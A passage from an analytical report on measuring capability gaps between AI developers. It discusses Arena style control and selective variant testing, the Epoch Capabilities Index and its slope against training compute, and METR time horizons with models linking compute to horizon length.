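Arena corrects for this with style control, which LMSYS introduced in *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds terms to the regression for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression then estimates how much voters reward each feature, and the ratings compare models as if their answers did not differ in these features. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. Between two equally rated models, an answer one standard deviation ahead in relative length would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a rating lead of about 43 points.

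Style control changed the order considerably. Without it, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth. Grok-2 mini, another small model, fell from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Comparing large and small models using the ratings without style control would have understated several of the gaps.

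The style correction can also remove real differences in capability. A model that works through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more often right, and the regression may attribute some of that advantage to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, which observational data cannot resolve. The list of style features is also incomplete. Newer models write more emotionally, and *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emoji and tone.

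Style control became the leaderboard's default in May 2025, so ratings copied from the site before and after that date measure different things. An analyst comparing older and newer models should refit both generations' ratings with the same method, and preferably report the gap with and without style control.

Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests how much of a rating can come from post-training alone. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, so all ten chatbots had the same pretraining compute. One chatbot started 207 points behind the version that NVIDIA, the base model's developer, had trained for chat. Its agent then worked for three more days, with access to the votes on its first attempt, and cut the gap to 35 points. The chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The ratings already include style control, but they are based on only about 800 votes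 in the first round and 1,100 in the second. Across the ten models, changes in ratings had no clear relationship with changes in benchmark scores. At the slopes implied by the Llama models, the 172-point gain would require more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. This conversion is loose because the two sites have different voters, but post-training could hide a large compute advantage or be mistaken for one.

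### Private testing and selective release

Developers can also influence which of their models receive a public rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site and could then publish the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

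Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 equal variants, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 10 points if each rating has a standard error of 5 points.

In a reply published in 2025, Arena put the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits this calculation, and said the bias fades as visitors cast fresh votes on the released model. Singh and colleagues had suggested boosts of over 100 points, but Arena pointed out that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. Arena seems right about this part of the dispute. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

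Eleven points is small compared with a gap of 100 or 200, but it is over half of the apparent change between the two Llama generations. The bias largely cancels if both developers select in the same way, but if only A does, the gap looks too wide at release and narrows over the following months, which someone could mistake for B catching up. Using ratings from several months after release avoids most of this problem.

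More votes do not remove the effect of choosing between variants that really differ. Arena argues that any large boost must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. "Better" here means preferred by Arena's voters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complicates this argument because the variant with the high rating was not the one Meta released. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released version was not tuned for the leaderboard and ranked lower. Pairing the first variant's rating with the released model's compute would therefore combine figures from two different versions.

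Singh and colleagues also argue that access to Arena's data is unequal. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test the effect of this data, they trained a model on mixtures containing increasing shares of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Against a fixed opponent, that would be an increase of about 200 Arena points. But Arena objects that ArenaHard is a static set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so no human voted on any of these answers. Arena data therefore probably helps on Arena-like prompts, but the experiment doesn't establish how many points it adds to a real rating. If the largest developers get more of this data with each generation, their lead over smaller rivals could widen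 on the leaderboard for reasons unrelated to the slope.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Arena has since promised to mark retired models clearly, but this won't restore the missing battles. Their absence matters for comparing generations because Bradley–Terry ratings assume that a model's strength relative to the others stays the same over time and across prompts. A retired model's rating reflects the questions and standards of its own time. If today's voters ask harder questions, the gap between two retired models may be smaller than the same pair would show now, and nobody can correct this from the old votes alone. The approach LMSYS took with GPT-4 in 2023 would work here too. Arena could bring back a large and a small model from an old family and let current voters judge them alongside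 a new pair.

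## Gaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the case for a constant gap

Old and new models can be tested on the same benchmark questions, so benchmark scores don't depend on the shifting standards of Arena's voters. But each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Ho and colleagues addressed this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI keeps a version of that scale, the ECI, up to date. The numbers used to argue for a constant gap also come from their paper.

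### How the index turns scores into capability

The method gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a steepness, α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The Arena formula is the same, except that it has an opponent in place of the benchmark and no steepness term.

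Steepness determines how large a capability gap looks on a test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steepness of 0.21, models with ECIs of 140 and 150 should score 25% and 72%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a steepness of 0.08, the same models should score 39% and 59%.

Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are in difficulty. For example, if two benchmarks each have a steepness of 0.1 and a model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, its capability must be about 20 points above the first difficulty and 20 below the second. The benchmarks are therefore about 40 points apart. If a second model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a third scores 50% on the hard one, their capabilities are also about 40 points apart, although they have no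 test in common. In practice, a computer fits all the values at once to the whole table of scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing scores zero, and adjusts for known errors in the questions. It takes each model's best result on each benchmark and leaves out models released before 2023. METR's time horizons are one of the 59 inputs, so the ECI and the time horizon are not fully independent measures.

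As with Arena ratings, the scores determine only relative positions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because stretching the whole scale and reducing every steepness to match changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues fix both by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the first scale, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points.

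The fit uses only benchmark scores, not training compute, and Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute, release date or developer. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, that is therefore a finding about models, because the method doesn't guarantee it.

### The revision of November 2026

Epoch AI changed the fitting method in November 2026 but kept the formula for the expected score. The old fit chose the single set of values that minimized the squared errors plus a small penalty on large values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced the new fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark. A model's published ECI is the mean of its range, with a 90% interval.

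The new fit should help with measuring gaps because each draw contains a value for every model. An analyst can subtract one model's value from another's in each draw to get an interval for the gap. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The new fit also assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically miss the curve by 10 percentage points in the middle, the fit assumes they miss by about 4 where the predicted score is 95%. The old method gave a miss of a given size the same weight everywhere. The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of replacement value could matter because, on a benchmark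 with a steepness of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 69 points above the difficulty, while a score of 99% implies only 46 points. The full fit combines many scores, so the effect on any model's ECI will be far smaller, but the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

Nearly solved benchmarks give less precise estimates of capability under either method. Using a simple model of the ECI, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would place an AI model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4 points.

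Undetected errors in a benchmark can also shrink a gap. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that would score 95% with a correct key scores about 90%, which lowers its estimated capability by about 7 points at a steepness of 0.1. The estimate for a model that would score 50% falls by only 1 point. Epoch AI corrects for errors it knows about, and these can be numerous. In the first version of FrontierMath's lower tiers, 43% of the problems had errors.

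### What a tenfold compute ratio is worth

Ho and colleagues write their equation with natural logarithms, using F for training compute:

C = k · ln(F) + b

k is therefore the gain from multiplying compute by about 2.7, and a tenfold increase gives a gain of 2.3 times k. The table gives k for the three Llama families and for two alternative samples. The last column converts the gain into time at 0.55 units a year, the rate at which Ho and colleagues estimate the best models have improved since 2023.

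| Models | k | Units per tenfold increase in compute | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 9 |
| LLaMA 2 (July 2023) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 (July 2024) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 6 |
| Mean of the three families | 0.168 | 0.39 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (September 2024) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 8 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.51 | 11 |

On average, a developer with ten times its rival's compute and the same recipe would lead by 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. This is close to the gap between the original GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The frontier advances by 0.45 to 0.67 units a year (95% interval), so the lead equals 7 to 10 months of frontier progress, ignoring uncertainty in k.

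Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, which left out Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The figure for all models is probably too high because it includes some algorithmic progress. When they added release date to a regression across models, the results implied a k of about 0.12, the same as for LLaMA 3.1. They don't put much weight on that regression either, because compute and release date rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

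Ho and colleagues also found a break in the trend in April 2024, when the frontier's rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A constant gap of 0.39 units would therefore have equaled about 13 months of progress at the earlier rate and 7 months at the later one.

### The premises of a constant gap

For a fixed compute ratio r to give a constant gap on this scale, capability must be linear in the logarithm of compute, the slope must stay the same from one generation to the next, and better algorithms must raise both developers' scores equally, whatever the scale at which each trains. The gap is then k · ln(r) in every generation. With k at 0.168, a twofold ratio gives a gap of 2 to 3 months of frontier progress, and a fivefold ratio gives about 6 months. The elevenfold national advantage that Anthropic cites would give about 9 months if it carried over to individual models.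 The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic considers possible therefore requires something beyond the direct effect of compute, and its argument that compute also produces better algorithms is meant to account for the rest.

Ho and colleagues found a straight line across all models, but those models were trained with many different recipes. Each family has only four models, too few to distinguish a line from a gentle curve. Ho and colleagues accept that the relationship might not be linear.

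Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 suggest that each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points at larger scales. Llama 3.1's score rises by 10.1 points between the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, or about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. Between 70 and 405 billion parameters it rises by 3.5 points, or about 5 per tenfold increase. The rate also falls for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, from about 15 points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to about 10 between 7 and 32 billion, assuming Alibaba trained every size on the same amount of text. Llama 2 doesn't show this pattern, as its 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly below the 13-billion one. If the pattern were real, the gap would shrink as both developers scaled up, but the evidence is weak. The 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 104 to 121, which is wide enough that the rate may not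 fall in that family at all.

LLaMA 3.1's slope is more than a third lower than the average slope of the two earlier families. Taken at face value, this means the gap is shrinking.

The pattern persists in the September 2026 scores. Straight lines fitted to those scores, with compute calculated from parameters and training tokens, rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for LLaMA, 13 for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the older models' scores come largely from the same benchmark results. The intervals are also very wide. If the errors in different models' scores were independent, the difference of about 4 points between the LLaMA and Llama 3.1 slopes would have a standard error of about 7. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because models in a family were mostly tested on the same benchmarks and their errors should partly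 cancel.

However, the ECI gap between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models grew from 6.2 points in Llama 3 to 10.1 in Llama 3.1, released three months later. The Arena gap between the same pairs grew too. A real decline in the slope should not depend so much on which families one compares.

Even with more precise scores, the cause of Llama 3.1's flat slope would be unclear, because these models differ from the earlier ones in recipe, compute range and position on the ECI scale. The smallest Llama 3.1 model used about as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. The LLaMA and Llama 2 models score between 96 and 114, and the Llama 3.1 models between 115 and 129. Perhaps Meta's newer recipe gained less from extra compute, perhaps any recipe gains less at that scale, or perhaps a point at 120 represents a larger improvement than a point at 100. Data from these families cannot distinguish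 between the three explanations. For now, noise seems the safest explanation for the low third value, although the evidence leans slightly towards a falling slope.

More model families would help, but few are usable. Compute figures for closed models are scarce, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the index's coverage of small models is patchier because it concentrates on the frontier. For OpenAI's models, the gap between the full model and its "nano" version was 6.7 ECI points for GPT-4.1, 8.9 for GPT-5 and 10.2 for GPT-5.4. Without compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the gap widened because the compute ratio between the two versions grew.

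**Equal gains from better algorithms.** Ho and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress raises b and leaves k unchanged, so a new method adds the same number of points at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25. They call this assumption the most important shortcoming of their approach and say they lacked the data to test it. A test would need frontier models trained at very different scales, and too few exist.

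The main study behind the constant gap estimated how fast capability rose among models with similar compute. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year across 19 levels of compute, each with 3 to 10 models. They don't rise or fall steadily with compute, but they are so scattered that this gives little support to the assumption the constant gap depends on, which the study doesn't test.

Equal gains also require both developers to have the new method. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it scored 142.7. DeepSeek's best model that month, V3, scored 133.1, almost 10 points less. A month later DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, which scored 139.7, and the gap fell to 3 points. Most of the December gap came from OpenAI adopting reasoning training first, so attributing the whole gap to compute would have overstated compute's effect.

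### One number for many skills

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number explains 81% of the variation in scores on average. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images. Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse pattern.

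*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the index's single number with separate scores for abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The four-axis model predicts held-out scores much better than the one-number index, by about 1,000 ± 33 on a standard cross-validation measure. But the data include human test-takers, whose strengths differ sharply from those of AI models, so this result probably overstates the advantage of four axes for comparing models only with each other. The axes are also hard to determine, because only 6% of the table of scores is filled in. The runs settled on one set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as an expected improvement from each release to the next.

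If capability has several dimensions, a fixed compute ratio could produce a constant gap on one and a changing gap on another. The ECI gap would then combine these gaps in a mix that depends on which benchmarks were used to test the models. The eight benchmarks that best define the question-answering axis have no results for models released after about mid-2024, and the newest models are tested mostly on harder mathematics, programming and long tasks. The ECI gap between two 2023 models therefore reflects partly different skills from the gap between two 2026 models.

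Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models looked 0.12 units stronger on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI nevertheless sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI would understate closed models' lead over open-weight ones.

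### Whether the scale has equal intervals

Calling a gap constant only makes sense on a scale where a point means the same thing everywhere. Epoch AI says the ECI is such a scale, at least in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference depends on the curve the analyst chose. The logistic curve puts scores of 50%, 73% and 88% at equal distances on a benchmark with a steepness of 1. The scores don't require this spacing, and other S-shaped curves can fit them about as well.

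Ho and colleagues' own robustness checks support him on this. They replaced the S-shaped (logistic) curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. Whether a gap is constant can depend on which of the two is used. If B scores 50% and A 73% in one generation, and B scores 73% and A 88% in the next, the gap is one unit both times on the logistic curve, but on the straight line it falls by about a third, from 23 percentage points to 15. The effect would be smaller on the full index, because A and B would also take harder and easier tests.

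Lewis concedes that the choice of curve leaves the broad picture much the same. Models' ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their rank order, so a chart of ranks would look similar. This supports conclusions about large differences, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the evidence for a shrinking gap is a fall of about a third in the slope, and a modest stretching of the upper part of the scale would remove that fall.

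Lewis's deeper objection is that the method works only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. If the curves can differ in shape, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. An analyst could then choose a scale on which capability is exactly linear in log compute for a given recipe, and that recipe's gap would be constant by definition. Even with perfect benchmark data, the analyst could not tell which scale is right.

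Lags in months and compute multiples avoid the problem because they depend only on the point where B's score equals A's, and stretching the scale doesn't change that point.

### The faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that set a record for their group when they came out. The non-reasoning line rises 6 ECI points a year and is based on 10 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and is based on 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

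Recent models score above even the faster line. Extending that line to early November 2026 gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The comparison is approximate because the line uses scores from before the change to the Bayesian method.

A flaw in the scale that made progress appear to accelerate could also distort the gaps between models. Lewis suspects that some or all of the acceleration is an artefact. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills that reasoning models have. These benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. If the index began to give reasoning more weight just as reasoning models arrived, its trend would accelerate even if general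 capability kept improving at the same rate.

Epoch AI checked the acceleration against three other measures. It found a similar change in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. Lewis replies that the first two also combine older, shallower tests with newer, steeper ones, while WeirdML is a single benchmark. Epoch AI offers two other explanations. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

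Both accounts could be partly right. Epoch AI itself warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. In Ho and colleagues' paper, dropping benchmarks at random barely changed the overall rate of progress, and the median over 100 trials was 0.54 units a year. The rate therefore does not depend on a few unusual tests, but dropping benchmarks at random would not reveal a shift towards reasoning across the whole collection.

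Such a shift would affect gaps as well as trends. If A had reasoning models and B did not, adding more reasoning benchmarks would widen A's measured lead even if neither developer's models nor compute changed. The shift should have less effect on the gap between two models trained with the same recipe, which is another reason to estimate the slope within families.

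## Gaps in METR time horizons

Arena ratings and ECI scores use units that mean little outside their own scales, whereas METR's time horizon is measured by how long a skilled person needs for a task. If one model's horizon is an hour and another's is 15 minutes, the first can handle tasks about four times as long with the same chance of success. Measuring in time makes a gap easier to understand, but people can still disagree about whether the gap has grown.

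### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks from the suite METR introduced in January 2026. A typical task had about four human attempts. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

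An AI agent then attempts the same tasks with the same instructions, six times each, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t. One way to write it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s · (log2(h) − log2(t))

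where h is the horizon and s is the steepness, the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and a steepness of 0.6, for example, a model should complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks.

These percentages are averages over tasks that vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

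METR fits a separate steepness for each agent, so the ratio between two models' horizons can differ between 50% and 80% reliability. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one steepness for all agents predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared steepness, the ratio is the same at every level of reliability, and a given ratio corresponds to the same advantage in log-odds on any task.

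Errors in the human times affect horizons more than ratios between horizons. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the context than someone doing similar work in their own job. If this inflates every task's length by the same factor, both models' horizons rise and their ratio stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time, which depends on ratios between horizons, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

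An error that grows with task length would also distort ratios. METR may have had its strongest professionals attempt the hardest tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short relative to those for short ones. If recorded times grow only as the 0.9 power of an average professional's times, a measured ratio of 4 should be 4.7. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

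### The task suites of 2026

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less, and the best models were approaching that limit. METR therefore released a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) acknowledged that using a different pool of tasks slightly changes what a horizon measures.

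The new suite was nearly saturated within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, compared with about 5 hours for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5. Even if the Opus 4.5 figure were exact, the ratio between the two horizons could be anywhere from about 1 to 13. The real uncertainty in the ratio is smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and some of the errors cancel. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

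In November 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon gap between two models may therefore not hold for work that a program cannot score.

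A comparison across generations should use the same task suite for every model. If the horizon for A's newest model comes from the November suite and the horizon for B's comes from the January suite, the ratio between them partly reflects the difference between the suites.

### Horizons against training compute

The simplest estimate of how horizons grow with compute comes from *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a July 2025 LessWrong post. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of METR's 50% horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates. The slope is 0.694, so a tenfold increase in compute goes with a horizon about 5 times as long (10^0.694). The line explains 73% of the variation (R²). A second fit, using only four GPT models, has a slope of 0.509, or about 3.2 times the horizon for the same increase in compute. This fit is much tighter, but four points that all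 rise over time will usually lie close to a line.

Neither number measures the effect of compute alone, because newer models in the sample also have better algorithms. For example, the post notes that Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Release date predicts horizons better than compute does, as one would expect if algorithms account for much of the improvement.

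To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that compute rises 4.5-fold a year, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that horizons depend on the product of the two. Compute then takes about 18 months to rise tenfold, and algorithms improve about 5.4-fold in that time. The fivefold longer horizon thus comes from 54 times as much effective compute, and a tenfold increase in compute alone would lengthen the horizon only 2.5-fold. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that figure drops to about 2.1. Both figures assume that compute rises exactly in step with release date. It doesn't quite do so in the real sample, so the true effect should lie between these figures and the fitted one, if nothing else biases the fit.

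METR mostly tests models that were near the frontier at release, which may well bias the slope and could also loosen the fit. Recent models trained with little compute enter the sample only if they are unusually good for their compute, which flattens the slope. Older models trained with little compute also used older algorithms, which steepens it. Including weak recent models would help separate these two effects, and ideally all the models would share the same training recipe.

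### Converting capability scores into horizons

Ho and colleagues' paper on a single capability scale offers an indirect way to hold the recipe fixed. They compared models' capability scores, C, with METR's horizons and fitted the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. It gives the original GPT-4, at 1.60, a horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, a horizon of about 3 hours. METR's own figures are about 4 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes.

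The formula turns equal differences in capability into equal ratios of time horizons. With the recipe held fixed, ten times the compute adds an average of 0.39 units of capability across the three LLaMA families. Multiplying 0.39 by 3.69 and taking the exponential gives a horizon about 4.2 times as long. The same calculation for LLaMA 3.1, the newest family, gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

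The estimate of 4.2 assumes that the conversion holds for models that differ mainly in size, like those behind the LLaMA slopes. Ho and colleagues fitted it across models that differ in age, size and training, and the LLaMA scores can't be used to test the assumption. A larger model might gain a lot on question-answering benchmarks but less on long software tasks, which need training in using tools and recovering from mistakes. In that case 4.2 would be too high.

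The conversion also seems to overestimate horizons for the newest models. One capability unit equals about 24 ECI points, so the formula doubles the horizon every 4.5 points. Claude Fable 5.2, with an ECI of 174, is 24 points above GPT-5, which implies a horizon of more than 120 hours. METR's highest estimate for public models in November was 27 hours. The November tasks are harder than those behind the formula, and the model with the 27-hour horizon may have had a lower ECI, so the comparison is rough. But a fourfold difference is a reason to doubt the formula in this range.

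Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger discrepancy between converted horizons and real work. At 80% reliability, the horizons implied by models' ECI scores are 33 times those that OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times those that Google reports. For the frontier in September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data give about 12 minutes. A constant discrepancy would cancel out of a ratio between two models, but Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the conversion implies. If so, an advantage that looks fourfold on METR's tasks would be smaller in ordinary research work. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower the internal horizons whatever the model's ability.

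### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a relationship between compute and time horizons from assumptions about how AI research works. The paper mainly forecasts what happens if compute grows more slowly, but the relationship also has implications for two developers with a fixed compute ratio.

They start from two trends. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the total compute that developers spent on research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate. The model then makes three assumptions:

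- A horizon, H, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute, C, times an algorithmic multiplier, M.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, so M rises faster when a developer has more experimental compute, E, though ideas may get harder to find as M rises.
- Training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute.

The first assumption implies that

growth of H = γ · (growth of C + growth of M)

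where growth means the proportional rate of increase. The factor γ is the percentage by which a horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

For the second, Whitfill and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation in which the growth rate of M is proportional to E^λ / M^β. The exponent λ reflects how much experiments help, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of M adjusts until E^λ and M^β grow at the same rate. M then grows at λ/β times the rate of E. They estimate that this adjustment takes months rather than years at recent rates of compute growth.

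Since C and E both grow as fast as total compute, the two steps combine into

growth of H = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of total compute

Horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. A constant γ means the horizon is a power of effective compute, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of horizons.

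Whitfill and colleagues checked the straight line within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, with less care than METR usually takes, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The points flatten at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is not the most efficient use of compute at every size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same pretraining loss, the share of variation explained rose to 95%.

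The slope, γ, is about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A curve that flattens as compute grows explains 97% of the variance, slightly more than the straight line, but some improvement was inevitable because the curve has an extra parameter. Whitfill and colleagues call the test limited and accept that γ may be falling, in which case a fixed compute ratio would produce a shrinking ratio of horizons.

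The table converts each estimate into a lag, using the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 and the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026.

| Estimate | Recipe held fixed | Horizon ratio for ten times the compute | Lag at 7-month doubling | Lag at 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, all models | No | 4.9 | 16 months | 8 months |
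| The same post, four GPT models | No | 3.2 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Ho and colleagues' slopes, converted | Yes | 4.2 | 14 months | 7 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Yes | 2.8 | 11 months | 5 months |

The four estimates agree within a factor of two, but they share much of their data. All of them depend on METR's horizons, and the GPT models are a small subset of the sample behind the first row. Llama 3.1 contributes to both of the last two rows. The conversion gives 2.8 for Llama 3.1 alone, the same figure Whitfill and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 together. This match is mildly reassuring about the conversion, because the two figures rely on partly different ways of measuring horizons, but it is little evidence about other families. The estimates that include algorithmic progress should be larger than the others, but the GPT figure is below Ho and colleagues'. With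 so few models, differences of this size could easily be noise.

Extending the theory to two developers, A and B, implies that a constant compute ratio leads to a constant ratio of time horizons. If they share algorithms and A always has ten times B's training compute, A's horizon is always 2.8 times B's. If they share nothing and A also has ten times the compute for experiments, A's algorithms settle at about nine times the efficiency of B's, using a value of 0.95 for λ/β that Whitfill and colleagues take from earlier work on OpenAI. The horizon ratio then rises to nearly 8 over an adjustment period and stays there.

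The result depends on the assumption that only compute limits algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues make this assumption partly for simplicity, and it rules out AI systems speeding up research by doing more of the work. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, where they account for about two-thirds of the research input. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%. The effect is larger for two developers with separate algorithms. If they had equal numbers of researchers, the ratio between their horizons would be about 4 instead of nearly 8.

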